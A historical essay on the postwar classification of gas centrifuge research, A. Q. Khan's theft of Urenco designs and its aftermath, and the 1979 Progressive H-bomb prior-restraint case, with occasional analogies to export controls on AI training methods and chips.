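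Hartman, who worked on European affairs, thought classification would cause "terrible problems". In a letter of 10 March, he predicted that secret nuclear research in Germany would look like a weapons programme, and that secrecy would slow the technology down and force Washington to control exports to friendly countries. He also expected German companies to see classification as a plot to preserve the American monopoly on reactor fuel, and wrote that they might tell both governments "to go to hell".

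Carstens had the same worry about appearances. West Germany had renounced nuclear weapons in 1954 as a condition of joining the Western European Union, a defence alliance. If Bonn made centrifuge research a state secret, its neighbours might challenge the legality of the work. Herter thought this position was "weak". Martin Hillenbrand, who handled German affairs at the State Department, took it more seriously, and added that German firms might demand compensation if secrecy ruined their investments.

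American companies objected too. McCone told Herter that General Electric and Dow Chemical wanted to develop the centrifuge without classification, and spoke of an aversion to the "dead hand of bureaucracy". The Commission's own reactor division suggested that if openness let private firms enrich uranium cheaply, they could run the whole fuel business from the mine to the reactor, and competition would cut the cost of nuclear power. A government that classifies a cheaper method gives up this kind of benefit, which would go largely to people who have no interest in weapons.

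Groth visited the Commission in September, when the German decision was close. He said that state secrecy came a "bit late" and would discourage research and investment, and that he preferred ordinary industrial secrecy. But Groth, whose own centrifuges had gone to Brazil, conceded that state secrecy might have a "marginal utility" in preventing the spread of weapons. Many American officials privately thought the same about its usefulness.

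McCone was one of them. In June he told Herter that export controls and secrecy could "hold the line" only "for a while". On 30 August he briefed Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in a closed session. Its chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, said the Russians already had the technology and asked, "how secret is it?" McCone thought the question fair. He said that an industrial country such as Switzerland could develop centrifuges if it chose, and that bringing the secret under control "might be an almost entirely impossible thing". But he believed that "it is worth trying".

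The witnesses' argument required centrifuges to be easy enough to build to be alarming, but hard enough that secrecy would work. McCone joked that the technology might be within the capacity of "a group of Chicago gangsters". But when Senator Albert Gore Sr. asked whether Brazil was incapable of copying a machine it had bought, Marshall said it was, because the Brazilians lacked the knowledge. These statements are consistent only if a centrifuge plant is cheap to own but difficult to learn to build. If so, withholding the knowledge would delay others, though how long depends on how hard it is to learn.

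The Commission was itself learning how quickly a small team could develop gas centrifuges. The National Security Archive cites the historian R. Scott Kemp, who found that Union Carbide assigned no more than 15 people to the work in 1960. Within 15 months they could make every component and had run a working cascade. Few countries could have matched that pace, because the team started from Zippe's work and had a large industrial company behind it. Still, 15 months was short compared with the years for which officials hoped to hold the technology back.

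### Where the line fell

The State Department sent its embassies in Bonn, London and The Hague a classification guide on 27 July 1960 and a revised version on 19 October. Kleemans describes the document handed to the Dutch as two pages long. It made three main subjects secret: the design and operation of cascades, the design and operation of plants, and "new and improved" centrifuges, including any that reached a stated level of performance. Charles Sullivan, one of Herter's advisers on atomic energy, summed up the policy for Congress: "What we are trying to classify are any further developments."

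An official could apply this rule without guessing at anyone's intentions. Any report on linking machines together was secret, however poor the machines were. For a report on a single machine, the official compared the machine with the number in the guide. Officials in four countries are more likely to agree about a number than about whether a machine is "dangerous". The number also revealed how good a machine had to be before the Americans worried about it, which was one reason to keep the guide confidential.

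Everything already published stayed public, including the German journal articles and Zippe's early reports. In July, British officials told their American visitors that someone might be able to use this work to build an inefficient plant that still produced bomb material. The Americans acknowledged the possibility but relied on a point Kistemaker had made in The Hague a few days earlier. The Germans had published widely on how gas flows inside a centrifuge and had released some data on cascades, but not the practical know-how. Kistemaker thought this know-how might be the key to any restriction.

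Kistemaker had reason to know both the strength and the weakness of withholding key details. In February 1953 the Americans had declassified much of their electromagnetic separation process but held back one component that had been especially hard to master. Kistemaker was building his own separator in Amsterdam at the time and had worked out a version of the same part. An American visitor saw it and remarked, "Ah, you found it." The small Dutch group had succeeded without the missing detail, but only after several years of effort.

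The guide therefore separated theory, which was already public, from the engineering needed to build a plant. The boundary moved with time, because "new and improved" meant better than what researchers had published by 1960. If someone outside the four countries later published a better machine, the guide would be restricting information that was already public.

### Four governments and a pair of leaks

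Everyone involved knew that one open laboratory could undo the arrangement. The Commission's staff wrote that the Germans could defeat any American classification by carrying on as before. The German government, in turn, could not legally classify its own research if British or Dutch research stayed unclassified. The British had already made their work secret, so the German decision depended on the Dutch, and the success of American classification depended on the Germans.

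Sullivan led an American team to Bonn, The Hague and London between 13 and 20 July. He was told to explore the idea and not to force it on the Germans. His colleague Philip Farley reported afterwards that the Germans had been receptive, "somewhat to our surprise". All three governments accepted that secrecy would help prevent the spread of weapons. The Germans asked that the talks themselves stay secret, since news of them would raise the suspicions that Carstens had described.

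In August the trade newsletter *Nucleonics Week* published an accurate account of the talks. Someone in Washington wrote on the telegram reporting it, "AEC is red-faced about leak. Germans are furious." One German diplomat, Herbert Müller-Roschach, protested that if this was what the Americans meant by classification, his government might be better off without it. The West German government went ahead with classification anyway. On 11 October *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* ran the story on their front pages, under headlines about a cheaper route to the atomic bomb. Two days later the German Foreign Ministry confirmed at a press conference that it was classifying the work. It said it had acted on "American suggestions", without mentioning that it had found the idea attractive itself.

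Burr notes that the October articles made the centrifuge's potential better known around the world. Before then, a government interested in enrichment would have had to follow specialist journals to learn that the method was becoming practical. Any newspaper reader could now learn from the articles that the United States considered it a serious route to a bomb and was trying to suppress it. When several governments have to negotiate secrecy, it is hard to begin quietly, and the attempt can draw attention to the technology.

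The Dutch took longer. Kistemaker warned his government that neither his research organisation nor Dutch industry would welcome secrecy, and that it would complicate work with the Germans. Diplomats in The Hague understood the danger of spreading nuclear weapons but worried about introducing secrecy among scientists used to talking freely. According to Kleemans, the German and Dutch authorities classified all their centrifuge work as secret on 10 March 1961.

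Kleemans notes how differently the two sides saw the request. American officials had doubted that they could get other countries to adopt their rules and had prepared a fallback, while the Dutch felt that they had little choice. In 1998 Kistemaker recalled that in those days "America made the rules", and called the attempt to keep such developments secret "ridiculous". A. Q. Khan's theft of Dutch designs in the 1970s may have coloured his view.

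The four governments never wrote down their understanding, which officials called a "gentlemen's agreement". In 1965 the Commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was still pressing for a formal agreement and reporting strong resistance, particularly from the Germans. The National Security Archive suggests that Bonn wanted to keep its freedom of action. Because nothing was written down, each government could describe its secrecy as its own decision, but the others had no right to complain if it changed its mind.

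### Closing the field to American companies

In the United States, the Commission at first allowed some private work, and a limited number of companies with access permits could see its secret centrifuge data. This arrangement ended on 30 June 1964, when the Commission barred industry from anything it developed afterwards. In November 1965 Seaborg wrote to McGeorge Bundy, the President's national security adviser, that the Commission had made the change to tighten control of the technology and to strengthen the American position with foreign governments by showing how determined the United States was. It would have been awkward to press the Germans to restrain their industry while American firms received government centrifuge data.

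The Commission also stopped exchanging classified centrifuge information with Britain, its closest ally. They had shared it under an agreement on civil nuclear energy, but the Commission declared that its latest results amounted to production technology, which the agreement did not cover. No other country had such an arrangement, so American progress was now closed to everyone outside the government's own programme.

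Four companies still had permission to continue in two partnerships, General Electric with Allied Chemical and W. R. Grace with Electro-Nucleonics. They could do laboratory research with their own money, provided they kept it secret. They had no access to the Commission's current work, and Grace and Electro-Nucleonics had never seen any of its secret centrifuge data. According to Quist, the Commission asked four companies, almost certainly these, to give up centrifuge research in the middle or late 1960s, and all four complied.

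The 1960 guide specified which results researchers had to keep secret, and the companies were apparently keeping theirs secret. The Commission now wanted them to stop the research itself. Restricted Data included what the companies discovered for themselves, but Quist describes a request, and no court ever considered whether the Commission could have enforced it. Large companies that depended on the Commission for other business had good reasons not to challenge it. A small firm or a university researcher with less to lose might have refused.

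### The 1967 review

Around January 1967, as the United States prepared to negotiate a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, a Commission task force reviewed the whole policy. It found that the centrifuge, especially in its current American form, could lead more countries to acquire nuclear weapons, and to do so sooner. An Oak Ridge study in 1961 had judged the chances of finding a deliberately hidden centrifuge plant to be "very poor". If inspectors could not be relied on to find a plant, there was more reason to keep anyone from learning how to build one.

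The task force counted how many Americans had ever held clearances for centrifuge information. Burr gives the figure as 495 in one passage and 600 in another. Both are far smaller than the 20,000 people with clearances for gaseous diffusion and the half a million or so with clearances for nuclear weapons. The government could keep the group small because it controlled almost all the American work and did not need centrifuges to enrich uranium. Confining a method to 600 people would be much harder if thousands of engineers used it in their daily work.

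The task force recommended keeping the domestic restrictions and the arrangements with the Germans and Dutch. It also acknowledged that a country without the latest technology might make "significant progress" with unclassified information alone. Union Carbide had estimated in 1964 that an advanced country with no American knowledge would need about eight years to produce material for its first weapon. By that estimate, a country that began in 1960 with what journals had published by then would have been about a year from finishing when the task force made its recommendations.

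## The theft and spread of centrifuge designs after 1960

The 1960 understanding among four governments kept improvements to the gas centrifuge secret for about 15 years. Then Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in Amsterdam, took his knowledge of classified Dutch, German and British work back to Pakistan. The network he built there later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Historians disagree about how much difference the theft made, because Pakistan also needed materials, components and years of practice that Khan could not have carried home.

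### Who noticed

By the 1970s Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were developing centrifuges together through a consortium called Urenco. In 1972 Khan joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering laboratory that worked on the Dutch machines. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, in 1974, the year of India's first nuclear test, saying he was willing to return and work for Pakistan. He stayed in the Netherlands until the end of 1975.

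Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, was the first person known to have suspected his colleague Khan. He later told investigators that in mid-1975 Khan had asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's house. The Dutch interior ministry's review of his case, *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), established that in 1975 he twice rang FDO's parent company anonymously to report his suspicions of a foreign colleague. He spoke to a director's secretary and saw no sign that anyone acted. It is unclear whether he gave Khan's name. In 1976 he raised the matter with his supervisor during a car journey, but only in general terms, because he knew that the supervisor and Khan got on well. Veerman had needed a security check to see the centrifuge material, and he was surprised that a foreign colleague had access to it.

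The Dutch government also had doubts about Khan. In a January 2006 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, Justice Minister Donner explained that a security official at the economics ministry had got Khan moved off centrifuge work in 1975. Officials then made a limited inquiry and found no grounds to go further. In December 1975, according to David Albright's *Peddling Peril*, Khan flew to Pakistan with his family among the holiday crowds. The reassignment had ended his access, but he had already had three years of it, and nothing prevented him from leaving.

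Veerman made a detailed report in September 1976 to the parent company's directors and an officer of the security service. He told the police in 1980 that he had alerted his superiors earlier, while Khan still worked at FDO, but a 1979 government inquiry dated his first warning to the September meeting. In mid-1977 he showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked him for photographs of items classified as state secrets. Veerman said a director thought it would be better to burn the letter. FDO applied for permission to dismiss Veerman that October, and he lost his job the following July. The Dutch whistleblowers' authority later found it plausible that his reports were connected with the dismissal.

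Slijper (2004) attributes Khan's success partly to such security problems and partly to help, some of it unwitting, from former teachers and colleagues. The people at FDO trusted Khan, and the firm also had business to protect. The annexes to the 1979 inquiry, which the Dutch campaign group Stop Wapenhandel has published, include a letter in which FDO recommended Khan and a summary of the firm's deals with Pakistan.

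Urenco's other members heard about the breach late. Hansard (1980), the British parliamentary record, shows that the MP Tam Dalyell asked why the Dutch had waited four years after learning of it to tell Britain. The prime minister replied that the Dutch inquiry had examined how well Dutch officials understood what Khan was doing, but that she could not discuss its findings.

### What Khan took

The Dutch government published a version of the 1979 inquiry in 1980. Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch website on the history of nuclear power, quotes its conclusion in *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*. The investigators could not prove that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed them to a foreign power, but they thought it plausible that Pakistan had obtained centrifuge information through him. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, the published version left out the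 secret text's finding that Khan had got hold of parts of a very advanced centrifuge technology. The ministers released the main secret text only in late 2005, with names removed.

Economics Minister Brinkhorst told the Tweede Kamer in 2006 that Khan had "probably" taken no blueprints, but had taken his contacts with Urenco's suppliers and his knowledge of them. An opposition member objected that international inspectors had found blueprints in Iran that supposedly matched the Dutch ones. American accounts are more definite. The National Security Archive writes that Khan stole blueprints, and the Carnegie Endowment (2006), an American research institute, writes that he also stole parts and lists of component manufacturers.

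Veerman's story of drawings at Khan's house supports the American version, but it comes from one witness, whose accounts of other events varied. The Dutch inquiry also had reason to be cautious, since it could find no proof of what Khan had carried out of the building. Whichever account is right, the supplier contacts were probably among the most useful things he took, because they showed Pakistan where to buy components. Brinkhorst said the inquiry's text had needed editing before release because its details of suppliers and components amounted to a kind of shopping list.

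Brinkhorst also told parliament that centrifuge technology had not been secret until the early 1970s, but Kleemans found that the Dutch classified all their centrifuge work in March 1961. If a minister who had studied the case could make this mistake, the classification may have been less well known in Dutch industry than the 1960 negotiators had hoped.

### The Dutch prosecution

Dutch prosecutors moved only after 1979, when it became clear that Pakistan was enriching uranium. Donner defended the delay on the ground that suspicion alone could not support a criminal case. The Dutch archives inspectorate, the Rijksarchiefinspectie, set out the later steps in *Rapportage vermissing strafdossier A. Khan bij de rechterlijke macht in Amsterdam* (2005):

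| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 1981 | Prosecutors decide to bring Khan to trial for taking data covered by secrecy rules |
| 14 November 1983 | An Amsterdam court sentences him in his absence to four years in prison |
| 28 March 1985 | The appeal court declares the summons void, which annuls the conviction |
| August 1985 | Prosecutors drop the case |

The summons had gone to an address where Khan was not living. The appeal court never questioned the evidence, so prosecutors could have started again. Donner told parliament that they saw little point in doing so, since Pakistan would not extradite Khan and a new summons might also go to the wrong address. He said the case was closed in 1986, a year later than the date the inspectorate gave.

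According to Kernenergie in Nederland, the authorities sometimes let Khan visit the Netherlands on humanitarian grounds, and in December 1988 they detained and expelled him. Ruud Lubbers, a former prime minister, suggested in 2005 that the CIA had interfered in the case. Donner answered that he had found no sign of American influence in the files.

The criminal file has disappeared. Two of the judges from the original trial asked to see it in January 2004, but the archivist could not find it. Donner thought staff had probably destroyed it in the 1990s under the normal rules. The inspectorate concluded that those rules required the court to keep the core of the file permanently, and that the archive's records were too poor to show what had happened. Only the original judgment and the appeal ruling were found.

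The people and firms who supplied Pakistan fared little worse. Courts acquitted FDO and another Dutch company in 1984. FDO's lawyer recalled that investigators were looking into parts the firm had sent Khan in Pakistan at his request. In July 1985 a court sentenced Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman and friend of Khan, to 12 months for illegal exports and for helping the Pakistani programme. Twenty years later another court sentenced him to a year, with eight months suspended, and fined him €100,000. By then Slebos had said on television that he helped because he thought Pakistan should have the bomb. Donner explained that Dutch law had no separate offence of helping a country to develop nuclear weapons, so prosecutors had to rely on breaches of export rules.

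### What Pakistan still had to find

Burr writes that espionage alone was not enough to give Pakistan a nuclear capability, and that Khan and his associates also needed secret networks to buy dual-use equipment and technology. American diplomats followed some of these purchases. In a February cable, the US Embassy in The Hague (1979) reported Dutch assurances that Pakistan had got no help in the Netherlands and that its approaches to West German firms had failed. The embassy added that a Swiss company had eventually supplied what Pakistan needed to make one component. *The Khan Affair* (1980), a September cable from the same embassy, identified the supplier of 6,500 hard steel tubes that had gone from the Netherlands to Pakistan, reportedly without an export licence.

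Pakistan's engineers also had to learn by doing. *Pakistan's Bomb*, in The Nation, quotes a letter of 4 June 1978 in which Khan reported that his machine had produced the right result in a test for the first time. He had left Amsterdam about two and a half years earlier and was still running tests on a substitute gas instead of uranium. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Khan later claimed that the plant at Kahuta was making weapon-grade uranium by 1982.

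Export controls on parts could therefore still have slowed Pakistan after it had the designs. A company applying for a licence has to name the buyer and the intended use, but Pakistan's buyers could get round this by ordering goods that were on no control list, or by ordering through companies that hid the real customer. Brinkhorst gave the example of Philips, which had sold spare parts for cooling machines to a chemical company in Islamabad. Philips assumed that the company would use the parts itself, and nobody asked until much later whether the company was a front.

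Governments have since closed some of these gaps. Brinkhorst described a 1994 European regulation on dual-use goods and a "catch-all" rule that lets officials require a licence for an unlisted item when they have reason to suspect the buyer. He told parliament that buyers now rarely tried to get high-grade goods from the West and instead sought less advanced, unlisted ones. This is some evidence that the controls work, though it could also mean that buyers no longer needed the best goods.

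The Carnegie Endowment puts much of the blame on the governments of advanced countries, including the United States, for not correcting these weaknesses. The National Security Archive describes the American effort to stop Pakistan's nuclear program as half-hearted, because Cold War priorities came first. George Perkovich, an American specialist on nuclear policy, finds no single moment in the public record when a covert operation or a policy decision would have made Pakistan give up. He notes that American intelligence archives hold a great deal he has not seen.

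Once Khan had the centrifuge designs, no government could make them secret again, but export controls still gave officials a new chance to intervene with each shipment of parts. Similarly, a rival that steals a method for training AI models still needs chips, which governments can restrict even after the method has leaked.

### Iran, Libya and North Korea

During the 1980s and 1990s Khan's organisation turned from buying to selling. It supplied Iran with equipment and design information. According to Burr, the early transfers were apparently of poor quality, but those of the late 1990s were more advanced machines based on Dutch designs. The network also began offering entire enrichment plants and a nuclear weapon design.

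These sales were largely beyond the reach of the 1960 understanding. Britain, the Netherlands, West Germany and the United States could prosecute people who broke their secrecy laws, but a Pakistani official selling to an Iranian one had broken none of them. After a single theft, Pakistan could pass the technology on repeatedly. Brinkhorst called this "secondary proliferation" and thought governments would have to fight it with international agreements and diplomatic pressure.

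Burr notes that it is disputed whether the transfers gave Iran a meaningful "head start". Iran's programme stayed largely secret until 2002, and in 2015 the number of its centrifuges of the type Pakistan had first supplied was still a central issue in international negotiations. This slow progress might suggest that Khan's customers did not receive a complete recipe, but a government that wants to keep its programme hidden, or has not decided whether to build a bomb, may also choose to go slowly.

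### Kemp's argument that theft was unnecessary

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks governments have put too much faith in restricting technology. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. It draws on the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and on once-secret American and British studies. Nextgov, an American news site, reports that he examined 21 programmes. Kemp told MIT News, his university's news service, that existing policies would not have stopped past cases in which countries developed centrifuges.

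Kemp begins his case with the openness of the 1950s. Gernot Zippe finished his work on the simple Soviet machine in July 1960, before the new secrecy took hold. His final report was unclassified and went to a list of readers, and Britain's centrifuge programme started from it. Mahdi Obeidi, who directed Iraq's programme, has said that his copy came from an Italian on the original list. Small teams could also make progress, as the Oak Ridge group had. Australia's programme began with two engineers and had no more than six researchers in its first three years.

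If Kemp is right, the governments that classified "new and improved" centrifuges in 1960 protected the wrong thing. Those machines matter most to a company that wants to sell reactor fuel at a competitive price. A government that wanted a few bombs could use the older, simpler machine, which had already been described publicly. An Atomic Energy Commission task force conceded in 1967 that a country might make substantial progress using unclassified information alone. On this view, Khan stole designs for the better machines because he happened to work near them.

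Kemp therefore wants non-proliferation policy to focus on why governments want nuclear weapons. He adds that a hidden centrifuge plant is extremely hard to detect, so inspectors cannot be relied on to make up for failed technology controls.

### The replies

Pakistan is the obvious counterexample to the claim that nearly any state could build a simple centrifuge alone, because it had weak industry and depended on foreign suppliers for parts, special materials and advice. Kemp's supporters can answer that Pakistan bought abroad because it was quicker, and that the designs Khan had brought home were more demanding than the simple machine. The purchases cannot settle what Pakistan would have managed to build if the suppliers had refused.

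Iraq's case complicates both sides' arguments. Iraq had Zippe's open report, as Kemp's argument would predict. In the late 1980s, engineers who had worked on German centrifuges also brought it classified designs, and a German court convicted one of them of treason in 1999. Iraq would hardly have sought these designs if the open report had given it everything it wanted. But the leak does not show that Iraq needed them to make bomb material, since a faster machine would have been useful even if the open design was enough.

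Union Carbide's 1964 estimates also count against Kemp's strongest claim, since the company thought that countries with little industry probably could not develop a centrifuge by themselves. But Kemp argues partly that design and manufacturing tools have improved since then, so presumably fewer countries would now be unable to do so.

Peter Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, welcomed Kemp's article as well researched and worth debating, but doubted that it would resolve a question that had divided American nuclear specialists since 1945. Part of the difficulty is that building one working centrifuge is much easier than running a plant full of them for months. Union Carbide had expected linking the machines together to take much of the time. Evidence about small teams and single machines bears mostly on the easier task of building one.

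### How much delay secrecy bought

Comparing Pakistan's timetable with a 1964 Union Carbide estimate gives a rough idea of how much time the theft saved. Khan left Amsterdam in December 1975 and claimed weapon-grade output by 1982, so the work took six or seven years. Union Carbide had estimated that a country with limited industry would need seven years if it knew of the American work. The National Security Archive reports the estimate without that knowledge as about nine years, while the summary sent to the White House puts it at 12. If Pakistan had limited industry, the theft saved it about two years by the first figure and five by the second. If it was instead a country with little industry, it might never have succeeded alone.

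That calculation relies on a contractor's forecast and on Khan's own claim, which he had reason to exaggerate. Pakistan also had other sources of information about centrifuges, so its case can't isolate the effect of one theft. If Kemp's evidence is right, buying parts and building a plant accounted for most of the six or seven years, and the stolen knowledge shortened that work only by showing Pakistan where to buy.

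Counting known programmes cannot settle the matter either. Suppose 30 governments considered centrifuges after 1960. Ten gave up when they found that the best work was secret, and the other 20 started programmes, most of which succeeded. A historian who studied only those 20 would conclude that secrecy hardly mattered, because the ten it stopped would have left no laboratories, purchases or trials to study. Many other governments never wanted centrifuges, and counting them as successes for secrecy would overstate its effect. The count would also miss any country that built a plant without being caught, and such a case would support Kemp.

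The best evidence would be cabinet and laboratory papers from governments that considered centrifuges and dropped the idea, with the reasons they gave at the time. Reasons such as expense or having no need for a bomb would support Kemp, while being unable to find out how to build centrifuges would support the officials of 1960.

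## The Progressive case and secrecy for privately written work

Khan learned about centrifuges inside a secret programme, so Dutch prosecutors could charge him under ordinary secrecy rules. The American doctrine that nuclear information is born classified goes much further, because it covers people who have never seen a government secret. Officials had prevailed in earlier disputes without going to court, but in 1979 the government invoked the doctrine in court to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The court's order held for six months, until a newspaper printed much the same information.

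### Cuts to Scientific American in 1950

In early 1950 *Scientific American* was running four articles on the hydrogen bomb, which President Truman had just decided to develop. The physicist Hans Bethe wrote the second, in which he urged Truman to reconsider. He had shown a draft to colleagues, and the Atomic Energy Commission also saw it. According to the magazine's later history of the affair, the Commission sent a telegram to stop publication after part of the print run was finished. The editor, Gerard Piel, asked what the Commission objected to. It replied that any detail could endanger national security, but at a closed meeting it settled for some "ritual deletions".

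Quist writes that the magazine cut several sentences and destroyed the printing plates for them. It had also printed 3,000 copies with the original text. Piel's colleague Donald Miller suggested burning those copies, and the Commission's security officers agreed. Piel worried that someone would leak the dispute to Senator Joseph McCarthy, who was then hunting for Communists, so he told *The New York Times* first. The paper put the story on its front page on 1 April.

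Physics Today's *H-Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950) reported that Piel said the deleted statements included information already in print. It also reported that the Commission had told its own scientists not to discuss even the unclassified technical aspects of the bomb. Officials may have feared that readers would trust a published idea more once an expert like Bethe had repeated it. In 1979 Bethe took the government's side against *The Progressive*, saying in a sworn statement that large parts of its article should be classified and that the design ideas in it did not appear in the public literature. One of the magazine's experts cited Bethe's own 1950 article.

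### A private fusion company

The Commission spent much of the 1960s trying to write a rule for privately generated Restricted Data. In 1947 the Attorney General had advised it that Congress probably meant the Act to cover private work, but had suggested adding the words "whatever the source or origin" to make this explicit, which Congress never did. The question became urgent after 1960, when several American companies took up centrifuge research.

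In 1964 the Commission's staff drafted a regulation under which anyone who produced Restricted Data privately would need a permit to share it. The House Committee on Government Operations traced the draft's history. In 1965 a Justice Department lawyer, Wayne Barrett, told the Commission that the department was "not completely satisfied" that the Act applied to private data. The Commission's own specialist conceded that Barrett's arguments had "substantial merit". The department eventually accepted a draft with the references to criminal penalties removed. But when the Commission asked for public comments, the New York City Bar Association objected that Congress had never considered private data, because nobody outside the government was producing anything of military importance when it passed the Acts. In January 1969 the commissioners sent the legal questions out for another study, and the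 rule was never issued.

Later that year KMS Industries, a Michigan research company, consulted the Commission about its work on controlled fusion, which explored whether powerful lasers could start a fusion reaction in small pellets of fuel. The work had possible uses in weapon design, so in the Commission's view the company was creating Restricted Data in its own laboratory.

Without a rule to apply, the Commission went back to the no-fund contract, a device from the 1950s in which a company promises to follow the government's secrecy rules although the government pays it nothing. The Commission's lawyers had already rejected this as a general policy. They thought it "very unorthodox" to govern by negotiation, and feared that separate bargains would treat companies unequally. A contract also needed the company's consent. KMS had itself approached the Commission, but a company unwilling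 to sign could have forced the legal question that Barrett had raised.

The government had more control over inventors who wanted patents. Keith Brueckner, a KMS scientist, applied for a patent on fusion fuel pellets in July 1970. Three months later the Patent Office issued a secrecy order, which blocks the patent and forbids the inventor from disclosing the invention. It lifted the order in 1974 but then refused the patent because it considered the invention useful only in a weapon. The Energy Department sided with Brueckner, and a court overturned the refusal in June 1980.

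In 1980 the Energy Department was sponsoring secrecy orders on 76 privately owned patent applications, and such orders lasted 11 years on average. The Act also required anyone who made an invention useful in producing nuclear material, but did not apply for a patent, to report it to the department within six months.

### The article and the claim against it

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, wrote "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" from published material and conversations with government scientists. The editors of *The Progressive* wanted to show that nuclear secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security. The government did not argue in court that Morland had stolen documents or had access to classified information, although top Energy Department officials apparently suspected a leak.

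The government saw the article because the magazine's managing editor, Samuel Day, sent a copy to the Energy Department on 27 February 1979 and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Two days later the department's general counsel telephoned to say that the article contained Restricted Data. Duane Sewell, the assistant secretary in charge of weapons programmes, then offered to help rewrite the sensitive passages so that the rest could appear. The magazine's lawyer replied on 7 March that the magazine would print the whole article unless the government got a court order, and the government sued the next day.

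The government's lawyers accepted that some of the information was public. In Warren's (1979) summary of the argument in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, the government claimed the right to classify information from public sources "if when drawn together, synthesized and collated" it threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm.

This claim has some merit. Suppose 50 magazine articles each offer a different guess about how a machine works, and three of the guesses are right. A reader of all 50 does not know which to believe. A writer who picks out the right three and explains how they fit together gives the reader new information, even though every piece was already in print. But the claim has no obvious limit. A survey that identified which ten of 1,000 published AI training methods work at the largest scale would also give a rival new information, and on this theory officials could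 classify it although every paper it cited was public.

The magazine's lawyers relied on a Second World War case about a man named Heine, who had collected facts for Germany about American aircraft production from newspapers, catalogues, conversations and exhibits at the 1940 World's Fair in New York. An appeals court observed that all of this information came from sources open to anyone willing to find and sift it. The government's lawyers answered with a more recent case, in which a court held that a name deleted from a government file stayed secret even though an expert could work out whose it was.

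### Why the judge stopped publication

Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, temporarily barred publication on 9 March. On 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction, which preserves the situation until a court can decide the whole case. Warren worked from written statements by experts on both sides. He considered appointing a panel of neutral experts but decided it would only add more opinions.

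Judge Warren found that the article contained ideas vital to the bomb that he could not find in public sources, and that it had taken skill to tell relevant information from irrelevant. He did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would still need a large industry and talented scientists, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. As an example, he cited French physicists in the late 1930s who overlooked one simple step in their account of a chain reaction, a mistake nobody spotted for about a year.

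His legal reasoning had four main steps:

1. The Atomic Energy Act forbids disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe that this will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Warren held that disclosure includes publishing in a magazine, and the Act allows a court to stop a violation in advance.
2. An order that stops publication before it happens, known as a prior restraint, is almost always unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court allowed for rare exceptions, such as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. Warren thought that the details of a hydrogen bomb were the modern equivalent.
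3. The Supreme Court had refused in 1971 to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case because the papers were historical, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute applied.
4. A mistake against the magazine would damage press freedom, but a later court could correct it. A mistake against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

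The troopship comparison is weak. An enemy submarine can act on a sailing date the same night, whereas the country Warren had in mind would need years and a large industry to build a hydrogen bomb. In the Pentagon Papers case, two justices had required direct and immediate harm. Warren held that the article met this standard because it would speed up other countries' work, which is a very loose reading of "immediate".

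The statute gave him firmer support, but it also had problems. Justice White had suggested in 1971 that Congress might authorise a prior restraint if it did so expressly and within suitable limits. But the Act never mentions publication, and its definition covers "all data" on three broad subjects. The law professors Harold Edgar and Benno Schmidt searched its legislative history in 1973 and found nothing on whether Congress meant to cover publication.

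In the fourth step, Warren weighed a certain loss of freedom against the worst outcome imaginable without considering how likely that outcome was. That reasoning would justify blocking almost any informative article about hydrogen bombs. But he was right that wrongly blocking an article is easier to undo than wrongly allowing it, and that a judge with little time and conflicting experts has some reason to risk the more reversible error.

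Warren tried to avoid ruling. The Federation of American Scientists had urged both sides to settle, and he offered them a panel of two weapons scientists, two journalists and a senior lawyer, with ten days to work on the disputed passages. *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (the Press, New Zealand, 1979) reported that the editors refused to bargain over their right to publish. Warren said he was disappointed, because the result "may well establish a dangerous precedent".

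### Secret reports on a library shelf

While the injunction was in force, the magazine's lawyers learned that the government itself had published the secret. In May 1978 Dmitri Rotow, then a Harvard student, had found a weapons document in the public library at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. He wrote a paper about it, which the Energy Department classified. A year later he went back for the American Civil Liberties Union to see what else was on the shelves, and he found and copied a second report. A librarian who noticed what he was doing discovered that officials had declassified that report by mistake.

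The court papers concerned two such reports, which any visitor had been able to read for several years. The government agreed that one contained everything it had described as the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. Staff removed both from the shelves, and the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction.

Warren refused on 15 June. He held that a clerical error did not put the reports "in the public domain", and that the government could still protect information it had released by mistake if further release would harm national security. The evidence did not show whether foreign scientists or agents had read the reports. He also dismissed recent newspaper and magazine articles about the bomb as speculation and contrasted them with Morland's full account.

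Warren relied on an earlier ruling that classified information becomes public only through official disclosure, since readers have good reason to doubt rumours and leaks. That reasoning fits the two reports badly, because they were official documents that any reader would have believed. Eric Fygi, the Energy Department's deputy general counsel, similarly separated mistakes from decisions when he told the House committee in 1980 that the bar on reclassifying released nuclear information did not cover a document released through a clerical error. The distinction matters legally, but a foreign scientist would learn the same thing from a document whether it was released by mistake or on purpose.

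### The Hansen letter

Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, thought the government was applying a double standard. He believed it had let leading government scientists publish the basic ideas and was now punishing a journalist for putting them together. On 27 August he made this argument in an 18-page letter to three members of Congress and several newspapers. The letter disclosed substantially the same information as Morland's article.

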